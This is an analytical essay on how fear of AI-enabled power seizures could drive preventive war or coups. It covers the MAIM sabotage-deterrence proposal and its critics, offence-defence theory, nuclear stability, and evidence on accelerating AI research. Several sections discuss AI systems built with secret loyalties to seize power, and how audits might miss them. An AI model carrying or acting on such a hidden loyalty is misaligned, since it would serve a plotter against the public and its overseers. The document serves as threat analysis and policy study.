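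*Demonstrating Restraint* notes that writers on the subject differ dramatically over how likely preventive conflict is. It also points out that a modest increase in a frightened government's confidence in its rival, even if short of full confidence, might be enough to keep it from going to war.

### When nobody knows who will be able to seize power

The second argument starts from uncertainty about who will win. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Davidson, of Forethought, argues that preventing a coup is in everyone's interest because no small group has complete control today, and that if enough people understand the danger, they can watch for the steps that lead to a coup and make sure nobody takes them. In this argument, fear of a power grab makes people support safeguards that apply to everyone, including themselves.

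The argument matters for people who would like to rule alone, because it gives them a selfish reason to prevent anyone from doing so. People who would rather share power would support safeguards even if they knew they could win.

Suppose that sharing power is worth 10 to each of ten ambitious leaders, ruling alone is worth 50 and living under someone else's rule is worth 0. If each has an equal chance of winning an open contest, the contest is worth 5 to each, and all ten should prefer safeguards that keep power shared. With only two contenders, the contest is worth 25 to each, and both should prefer it. In this example, the contest is the better option whenever there are fewer than five contenders. Since Forethought expects rising costs and faster progress to reduce the number of leading AI projects, the argument that fear restrains rivals may become weaker as the danger grows.

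The case is also weaker if contenders overrate their chances. Seven equal contenders would each have about a 14% chance of winning, so the contest would be worth about 7 to each. If each believed their own chance was 25%, they would value the contest at 12.5, and all seven would reject safeguards that would have made them better off.

Now suppose that one of the seven becomes the front-runner, with a 40% chance of winning, while the others have 10% each. The contest is now worth 20 to the front-runner and 5 to each of the others. The front-runner stops supporting safeguards, but the other six still want them, so whether the safeguards hold depends on whether those six can still enforce them.

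Within a country, courts, legislators, investors and rival companies can often limit a leading AI company long before its executives could defeat the army. Most people also have no realistic chance of ruling the country themselves, so learning who the front-runner is doesn't make them want to seize power. But each of them might prefer that somebody else take the risk of opposing the front-runner. For example, an engineer who reports a secret loyalty in an AI system protects millions of people but may lose her job.

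According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a government has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and police because, besides refusing orders, they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Automating their work weakens both the check of refusal and the threat of overthrow, and could let a government predict and shut down protests before they put any pressure on it. The people who want to restrain a front-runner could therefore lose the means to do so while they are still the great majority.

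The situation may be especially dangerous once the front-runner becomes obvious. If the other six prepare new limits, the front-runner has a reason to act before they take effect. If the six doubt that the limits will arrive in time, one of them may try to seize power first. So the argument for mutual checking is strongest when people adopt safeguards early, before anyone knows whom they will hurt most. To keep the front-runner from later switching them off, the safeguards would have to depend on someone else, such as a court that still controls people who can enforce its orders.

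The argument that fear restrains rivals is much weaker between the two AI superpowers, because they are the only leading contenders and each already has some idea of who is ahead. Most other countries have a strong interest in preventing either from dominating the world, but it isn't clear they could stop one that was determined to try.

### How threats of sabotage are supposed to keep the peace

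The prospect of war might stop a frightened state from attacking its rival, but the rival could still build superintelligence, and the lack of interference would make it easier to seize power. If China is too afraid of nuclear war to interfere, the United States can keep developing superintelligence until it is able to dominate China.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI company Scale AI, proposed an answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They think states can hold one another back with threats to sabotage any AI project that seeks dominance. This is sabotage deterrence, and they named their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate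 the reasoning and answer critics. It has five steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that even nuclear-armed rivals would be at its mercy. Rivals wouldn't trust its promises, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
2. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Attempting one is therefore the clearest sign of a bid for dominance.
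3. AI projects are easy to damage. Their datacentres are huge, hot and difficult to put underground, their security is lax, and they depend on fragile chip supply chains.
4. A rival that sees a dangerous project can respond in stages. It might begin by spying and secretly disrupting training, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb datacentres or threaten other targets.
5. Since each state expects this response, none attempts a recursion. They then have a reason to negotiate over inspections and limits, which would be more reliable than spying and sabotage.

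Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has done it any harm, whereas under MAD it destroys a rival that has already attacked it with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja explicitly call MAIM a form of preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Mazarr thinks this misreads the lesson of the Cold War. In his view, peace depended on both sides keeping weapons that would survive an attack, so that neither could gain by striking first. He argues that MAIM "inverts" this logic by making readiness to strike first part of the system.

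### Can a state tell when to carry out the threat?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Mazarr recounts their argument, states have no obvious threshold for attacking, and their intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

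Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who is responsible. AI progress is gradual, so a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack (“salami slicing”). It might also move its work to hidden or widely scattered datacentres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

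In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis explains why it is hard to draw a line at automated AI research. A company that builds a better programming assistant has probably also built a better AI researcher, whether or not it meant to. The developers can't predict exactly what the system will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. Once a foreign government sees thousands of AI systems doing research on their own, it may have very little time to react.

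Inspections could help, and supporters of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can credibly threaten to sabotage a secret project only if it can detect the project, and it needs the inspections to do that.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving plenty of time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how devastating it would have to be. States could start with spying and a rough understanding of what is unacceptable, then refine both by talking.

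Vagueness can discourage a state from going too far, but it is less helpful to a rival that has to decide whether the state has done so. If ordinary work at a rival's datacentres had a 2% chance each month of looking like recursive self-improvement, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years would be about 70%. Reducing that to 6% would require a monthly chance of about 0.1%.

The best reason for responding in stages is probably that a false alarm would do less harm if the first response were mild, such as secretly corrupting a training run. Hendrycks and Khoja write that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, because any ambitious project would still be at risk. But they also want the early stages to show a rival how worried its opponent is and how much further it will go, which requires the rival to know who was responsible.

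### Would sabotage work, and would a state dare to try it?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a saved version of a model if someone corrupts its training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Destroying scattered AI chips of different kinds would be harder, and operators could turn off the power once they noticed the attack. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

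A state might also be too frightened to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The first argument for restraint is based on the danger of attacking, but that danger also counts against the third argument. If the fear of retaliation reliably stops states from attacking one another, it should also stop them from bombing datacentres.

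Even a believable threat of sabotage may not restrain a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman and colleagues that a state loses much the same thing by giving up its AI programme as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it might as well try.

The objection is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that keeping the present balance of power is worth 10 to a state and achieving dominance is worth 50. How often sabotage must succeed to deter the state depends on what a failed attempt would leave it with:

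| Value of a failed attempt | How often sabotage must succeed |
|---|---|
| 10 (no worse than holding back) | Always |
| 4 (it also loses its investment) | At least 87% of the time |
| −30 (rivals punish it severely) | At least 50% of the time |

If the state faces no penalty beyond the failure itself, even a 99% chance of sabotage doesn't deter it. Severe punishment makes deterrence much easier, but it requires attacking things other than AI projects. Abecassis expects MAIM to drift toward such punishment and warns that this would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely. He adds that risk-averse leaders might give up sooner than this kind of calculation suggests, while leaders who think their country's survival depends on winning might not give up at all.

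Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. The state running it would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods than a recursion. If the state kept refusing to negotiate and strengthened its defences, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile. That last inference seems unsafe because the security dilemma applies here too. A state that only feared sabotage would also strengthen its defences.

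RAND's advice on protecting datacentres conflicts with that of Hendrycks and Khoja. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash suggest scattering, hardening and duplicating datacentres so that rivals have less to gain from a preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making AI infrastructure more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

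Both sides want fear to restrain states, but they worry about different aggressors. Hardening datacentres discourages attacks on peaceful AI programmes, but it also protects programmes that are trying to achieve dominance. Whether hardening is safer than leaving datacentres vulnerable depends on whether attacks on harmless projects are a greater danger than successful bids for dominance, and hence on how decisive an AI lead would be.

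Perhaps the strongest reply from Hendrycks and Khoja is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that would exist without it. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands will spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them regardless of what is written about deterrence. States with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best systems. Clear warnings, agreed stages and inspections would at least make such conflicts less likely.

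This is a good defence of the policy, but it concedes a lot to people who think fear provokes rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja say that escalation between rational states is unavoidable without cooperative measures. On their account, fear restrains states only after they have built a system to manage it.

### Does sabotage replace a seizure of power or begin one?

If sabotage works, a frightened state can wait to see whether its rival really tries to seize power and then disable the attempt, instead of seizing power itself. In the earlier example with a preemption threshold of 40%, sharing power is worth 10, seizing it alone 8, two simultaneous attempts 3 and being the only one to wait 0. Suppose there is now a 20% chance that sabotage stops a lone attempt, which restores shared power for the victim and leaves the attacker with 4. Waiting while the rival acts is then worth 2, and acting alone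 is worth 7.2. If nothing else changes, the threshold rises to about 74%, so even sabotage that usually fails can make rivals much less likely to seize power first.

But this assumes that the state uses sabotage only in response to a real attempt and then stops, and neither is certain. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could then block the attack. The rival therefore has to act while sabotage still works, perhaps before it has good evidence of an attempt. It may also want to strike first if it fears that its own means of sabotage will be the next target.

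The saboteur's own AI programme matters even more. If the United States disabled every Chinese project and carried on with its own, it would gain the monopoly it feared China would get. In the first week, Chinese leaders would be unable to tell whether the operation was defensive or a bid for world domination. American leaders might not have decided either. They could begin by protecting the balance of power, then find that their country was far ahead and conclude that letting China recover would be reckless.

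A saboteur could make its defensive aim easier to believe by accepting the same limits on its own projects and letting outsiders check them. It could also choose a method that narrows the gap between the rivals instead of reversing it. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of MAIM, because it makes the two sides more equal. Theft would also be much less likely than bombing to start a war, though it would give more actors access to a dangerous model.

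### Why these restraints are weaker inside a country

When one nuclear-armed state attacks another, the victim can retaliate even after losing most of its forces. Nuclear weapons don't give a parliament that protection against its own president. The victims of a successful coup lose control of the police, the courts and the army, so the plotters have to fear punishment mainly before they win.

Coup plotters currently face a serious deterrent because they need many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. If AI replaced those helpers, as Forethought fears, attempting a coup would become much less risky, while attacking a nuclear power could remain just as dangerous. So a low probability of preventive war between states is little reason to think a self-coup is unlikely.

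A form of sabotage deterrence is also possible within a country. A government can usually cut off a company's electricity, seize its datacentres or arrest its executives. If executives know this, they have less reason to attempt a coup. The company has no lawful equivalent if the president is planning to seize power. It might secretly build an off switch into the army's AI systems, but officials who found the switch would reasonably see it as preparation for a coup, and executives could use it to carry one out.

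The government's power to shut companies down could stop a power grab, but it is also dangerous. A president who wanted to rule alone could accuse the leading AI company of plotting a coup, seize its models in the name of national security and use them against his opponents. It would be safer if the president needed a judge's approval to shut down the datacentres and had no right to use the company's models afterwards.

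## Does AI reward moving first, and can rivals see it coming?

Fear is less likely to cause a seizure of power if people can survive a rival's first move, or at least see it coming. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used these two conditions to explain when rivals can live in peace. He asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether anyone can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

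### Jervis's four cases

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Jervis divides this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If that amount is small, an arms race soon levels off. The second is whether the side that strikes first does better with the weapons both sides already own. If it does, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

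Armies and navies behaved differently in 1914 because their commanders held different beliefs about the advantage of moving first. Each army's commanders thought that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilisation, so both had reason to hurry. At sea, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns favoured the defender, so the navies of the same frightened countries prepared to defend themselves. The generals were acting on a mistaken belief, since trenches and machine guns turned out to favour defence on land too.

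Defensive preparations are easy to tell from offensive ones when the things that protect a state don't also help it attack. Fixed fortifications, for example, can hold off an invader but can't be used to occupy a neighbour's capital. When rivals can see the difference, a peaceful state can arm itself without frightening them, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by building offensive weapons. Jervis thought this comes close to abolishing the security dilemma, whereas an advantage for defence only eases it.

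| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful rivals have reason to strike first and can't recognise each other | Rivals alarm each other, but both can be safe at once |
| Preparations look different | Rivals get warning of an aggressor, but it may still win | Safest: peaceful rivals can recognise each other and protect themselves |

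In a stable democracy, defenders currently have the advantage over people trying to seize power, because plotters need many helpers and courts and police can stop them. But an outsider can't easily tell a company's security measures from preparations for a plot. If AI replaced the helpers, plotters could gain the advantage while their preparations stayed just as hard to identify.

Nuclear-armed states are in the same position for a different reason. Neither can stop the other's missiles, but Jervis argued that the victim's ability to destroy the attacker in return works like an advantage for defence. Both can be safe at once, and neither gains by firing first. They would move into the most dangerous case if AI let one of them destroy or block the other's nuclear weapons, or if their leaders came to believe it could.

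### How much an advantage for attack matters

The balance between attack and defence changes the preemption threshold. Suppose two rivals each value sharing power at 10, ruling alone at 9 and losing power to the other at 0. If only one tries to seize power and fails, that rival gets 1 and the other gets 9. If both try at the same time, each gets 4.

| Chance that a lone attempt succeeds | Value of trying while the rival waits | Value of waiting while the rival tries | Preemption threshold |
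|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4 | 6.3 | None: waiting is always better |
| 60% | 5.8 | 3.6 | 91% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 100% | 9 | 0 | 20% |

If attempts succeed less than about 56% of the time, even someone who is certain that a rival is about to act should wait. Above that level, the certainty needed to justify striking first falls quickly, because better odds make attacking more attractive and waiting more dangerous. Fear could therefore become a serious problem even if AI didn't make a coup certain to succeed.

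Jervis also argues that people who would lose little by waiting can watch what a rival does and respond, rather than guess. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait for an aggressor to reveal its plans. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger by the time it was sure of a threat, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries early.

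### Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

James Fearon, the political scientist who explained war as a commitment problem, doubts that AI would put nuclear powers in Austria's position. He argues that to escape nuclear deterrence, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets (essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania).

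The surprise attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to succeed in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Suppose the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% per weapon, and the rival could make this harder with decoys.

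Fearon thinks a perfect missile shield would be even harder to build, and a rival could go around it. Smugglers get large volumes of drugs into well-guarded countries, so a government might hide small nuclear devices in an enemy's territory. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon that no missile shield could stop.

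Jervis explains why a shield would still cause alarm. When two states deter each other by threatening each other's cities, weapons that protect people count as offensive, because a state whose cities were safe could attack without punishment. Announcing a purely defensive AI shield might therefore be the most threatening move a government could make.

Fearon also doubts that faster economic growth would let a country dominate nuclear-armed rivals. North Korea is poor and has less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. He compares great-power conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. Nuclear weapons have made it more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival would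 accept a very high risk.

The 63% figure depends on each weapon surviving or failing independently. A cyberattack on the system that carries launch orders could disable all 100 at once. Fearon replies that governments can disconnect these systems from outside networks and give crews printed codes. The disruption would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the system was restored. He admits he isn't sure what anyone could do if AI learned to brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

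Fearon gives good reasons to think that AI won't soon let one nuclear power conquer another, but leaders may not be persuaded. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he accepts that even a small improvement in one side's first-strike capability could make a crisis more dangerous, because each side would worry that the other was tempted to fire first.

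### What if AI speeds up its own development?

Fearon's countermeasures take time. A state can build more submarines or redesign its command systems, but a rival's AI might improve drastically before it finishes. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly think a modest lead could become decisive in this way.

The best current evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

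Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's main index of its models' abilities has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

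Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the report similarly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, though he notes that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could still appear and that the companies could choose to stop. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the kind of "recursion" that MAIM is meant to deter.

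The faster AI progresses, the larger the advantage a project gets from the same lead in time. Suppose a competitor trails by six months. At the old pace, it lags by half a year's progress. If both projects improve twice as fast, the same delay equals a year of progress at the old pace. If the pace then doubled every six months, the delay would equal two years of progress at the old pace in the next half-year and four in the half-year after that.

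METR's finding doesn't show that this will happen. Doubling the speed of research once is very different from doubling it repeatedly. The estimate also comes from one company and covers tasks with clear answers. Winning a war requires much more, including turning a brilliant design into factories, trained crews and weapons that work the first time. Fearon argues that these steps would delay even a superintelligence.

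A sudden lead in AI would therefore be most dangerous in attacks that need no factories, such as hacking command systems or manipulating officials. Fearon also finds these attacks the hardest to rule out. Whether he is right may depend on whether governments secure command systems before anyone has AI that could break into them. Governments can start that work now, before they know how good a rival's AI is.

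### How long does a lead last?

In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If only one company had been able to find them for years, it would have had a remarkable advantage over everyone who relied on that cryptography. The fact that both companies found weaknesses suggests that a lead in AI can be short.

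But the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether one was a week or many months ahead. They have also restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods, so almost nobody else knows what they know. The two leading companies may be close to each other but far ahead of everyone else.

The statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs", which implies that others could make the same discoveries. It also describes an existing defence, since the weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards approved by the US government. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

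This kind of secret knowledge rewards moving first, but only for a limited time. An attacker needs only one unrepaired system, while defenders have to replace the old cryptography everywhere. Once they have, the knowledge is of little use. Anyone tempted to exploit it would have to act before then, much as a state whose power is about to decline has a motive to attack preventively.

Other attack abilities also seem to be spreading quickly. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they expected AI to make sophisticated hacking cheaper and more accessible. If they are right, the developer with the best hacking tools won't be the only one with them for long.

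Fast copying makes a permanent monopoly less likely, but it doesn't make a seizure of power impossible. Suppose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the leader's present abilities after nine months. If a state needed three years to build a new kind of weapon, its rivals would have the same designs long before it finished, but a group that needed only a week to take over a government could finish before anyone caught up.

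METR's figures also don't prove that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

### Why a smaller lead may be enough inside a country

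Nuclear deterrence works because an attacker has to disable almost every weapon at once. But coup leaders may need only to control a few key places, paralyse the forces that could stop them and persuade everyone else that resistance is hopeless. An AI system that could disable 90% of an army's vehicles for a day might be enough to capture a government, even though it would be useless for disarming a nuclear power.

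If the state has already bought autonomous weapons, a domestic plotter who gains control of their software may also not have to build any. This would remove one of the delays that Fearon thinks would slow the military effects of AI.

Automation could deprive a country of a kind of defensive force that Jervis valued. He noted that some armies fight well only on their own soil. Citizen militias may repel an invader but refuse to join a conquest, so their neighbours have little to fear from them. Soldiers who would defend their country but refuse to arrest its legislators are a similar defensive force in domestic politics.

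For now, a government can shut down a company that has a much better AI model. An elected leader is more dangerous because he already commands some of the forces that would normally stop a coup. Even if he used the same models as everyone else, his advantage over rival politicians could be much more decisive than a company's lead over its competitors.

Fearon considers this problem only briefly. He notes that if AGI brought almost unlimited power, racing to get it first would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

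### Why preparations look alike

An actor who meant to seize power with AI would probably centralise development, tighten security and give AI to the military, but a responsible government might do the same. For example, centralising development in a single project could prevent a reckless race between companies, but it would also leave fewer people who could refuse an order.

The chips don't reveal much either. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, doubts that anyone could tell from outward signs alone whether a datacentre's work is civilian or military, or whether it is authorised. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so entwined that checking an agreement would require intrusive access to a country's military and economic secrets. Nuclear weapons inspectors, by comparison, know what kind of plant to look for.

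Jervis describes some ways governments have tried to tell the difference. They become suspicious when a rival builds something with no innocent use, such as a railway that would carry armies but little trade, or when it arms beyond what defence could require. In 1939 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, observed that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons.

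With AI, too, the useful signs of a planned power grab are things an innocent rival would have little reason to do. For example, a president can more easily explain why the army needs autonomous drones than why those drones should ignore court orders.

People can also misread the tests, because they tend to underestimate how threatening they look to others and so may mistake a rival's fear for ambition.

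Jervis adds that weapons and strategies that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, which is why many countries ban concealed weapons. A secret loyalty fits this description because a loyalty to one executive would be useless once everyone knew about it, whereas a loyalty to the constitution would still work if the developer announced it. A secret loyalty is the clearest sign of a planned seizure, but also one of the hardest to find.

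### How little a clean audit may prove

Suppose a president thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has built a secret loyalty into its models, and that it would use one to seize power. Auditors examine the models and find nothing. How much this should reassure him depends on how often such an audit would find a loyalty that was there:

- If it would find 30% of them, the probability falls only to about 15%.
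- If it would find 90% of them, the probability falls to about 2%.

A president with a preemption threshold of 10% would still act after the weaker audit but could wait after the stronger one. He may not know which audit he has, because nobody can count the secret loyalties that auditors have missed. Testers could plant secret loyalties in test models and see how many the auditors find, though a determined plotter might hide one better than the testers did.

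An audit also covers only the version of the model the auditors examined. If the company changes its models every few weeks, the audit will soon be out of date. Faster progress therefore makes AI systems harder to check as well as more powerful.

### What AI companies let outsiders see

METR had far more access to Anthropic than most outsiders get, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

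That is an ordinary commercial reason, and it may even be a good one for safety. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about its intentions from the redactions. Even publishing everything might not have settled the question of pace. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

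Anthropic's public and private statements have also differed in emphasis. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its best estimate just below 2 but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

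Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. A government that had relied on the August report would have had about three months' less warning than one that had read the private version carefully.

Companies may also become more secretive as their discoveries become more important. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* openly described two attacks found with its AI, neither of which affected any system in use. In December, when the weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name the algorithms. Their secrecy was sensible, since publishing the details could have helped criminals. But it shows that a company's openness about harmless results is weak evidence of what it would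 disclose when the stakes were high.

Official statements didn't make the threat much clearer. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two notices that American agencies released on the same day. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two notices.

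Foreign governments have an additional reason to worry, because the NSA spies on foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. Washington can plausibly see the companies' decision to tell the US government about the weaknesses as responsible disclosure, but Beijing could also plausibly see it as giving a weapon to an intelligence agency.

Restricting access to a dangerous model is similarly ambiguous. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model. The restriction gives defenders time to prepare, but it also lets a private company decide who has those abilities first.

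In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how capable rivals' systems are, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage argues, however, that competition at high speed makes developers cut corners. The events of 2026 so far support Brundage, because progress has become faster without becoming much more transparent.

### What would show that waiting is safe?

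Some observations would help a frightened actor judge whether it could safely wait. They concern what a rival could do and how likely anyone would be to notice, rather than the rival's general character.

| What to observe | Waiting is safer if | Waiting is more dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Competing AI projects | Others match the leader's results within weeks or months | Nobody can match them and the gap in abilities keeps growing |
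| Nuclear forces | Submarines stay hidden and command systems survive attacks by the best AI in exercises | A rival can track many submarines at once or is close to a working missile shield |
| Control of military AI | Several independent bodies can block an unlawful order | One person can give orders and remove everyone who might object |
| Audits | Auditors reliably find secret loyalties that testers have planted | Auditors miss them, or can't examine the models in use |
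| Access to the best models | Courts, legislators and other companies can use them for defence | A few people keep them for months |

None of these observations is enough by itself. A competing project only a month behind would offer little protection if the leading project could take over the government in a week. Excellent audits of a company's models wouldn't protect anyone from a president who could lawfully order the army to use different models.

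Long before a crisis, an official can check who is able to command the army's AI without knowing anyone's secret plans. Evidence about a rival's unreleased models is much harder to get and goes out of date faster. A country that arranged its armed forces so that no single person could misuse them would have less need to guess what a rival was developing in a datacentre.

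## What past coups and wars show

Few wars seem to have started because one state feared that a rival would strike first. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 were preemptive.

### How often states strike first

Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. His three cases are the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967.

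RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, reports two reasons why preemptive wars are so rare. Leaders who plan an attack try to hide it, so their victims rarely get the chance to strike first. Leaders also know that a crisis can tempt both sides to attack, and they use diplomacy to avoid wars they would rather not fight. Political concerns can also deter a first strike. In October 1973 Israel could have gained a considerable military advantage by attacking Egypt first, but it held back because of the likely international reaction. Egypt and Syria then attacked, and Israel eventually drove them back.

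The first reason, that aggressors achieve surprise, isn't very comforting. If it explains why preemption is rare, then victims failed to strike first because they didn't see the attack coming, not because fear restrained them. In a struggle over AI, they might not get a second chance.

We also can't infer how likely a frightened state is to attack from the fact that three of 67 wars were preemptive. We would need to know how often states expected an imminent attack and waited. Those three wars could represent 1% of the crises in which a state expected an attack, if there were 300 of them, or half, if there were only six. Another political scientist, Stephen Van Evera, thinks there were more than three cases, and points out that preemptive wars have been devastating even if they are rare.

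Preventive wars are much more common. RAND's study lists eight wars between great powers since 1792 in which at least one side attacked partly to stop its relative power from declining. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) estimates that 29% of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997 were preemptive or preventive, or between 19% and 33% depending on how the wars are classified.

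Lindley couldn't separate preemptive from preventive attacks because his data don't show how soon the attackers expected trouble. He also had to infer their motives, so he assumed an attack was one of these two types if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. But a contented state can have other reasons for war, and an ambitious one can attack mainly out of fear. His best evidence that the contented attackers were afraid is that they had less than half the power of the states they attacked, whereas ambitious attackers were usually at least twice as strong as their victims.

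Past wars between states suggest that fear of a shift in power is more likely to cause war than fear of an imminent strike. A government is therefore more likely to go to war because it expects a rival's AI programme to be overwhelming in five years than because it expects an attack next week.

### Were the three fears justified?

Betts (2003) approves of only one of Reiter's three cases. He blames the war of 1914 on mistaken hopes for a quick victory and on plans that required every army to mobilise as soon as any other did. Some scholars doubt that the 1914 war belongs among Reiter's cases, because they think the great powers fought mainly to keep their promises to allies.

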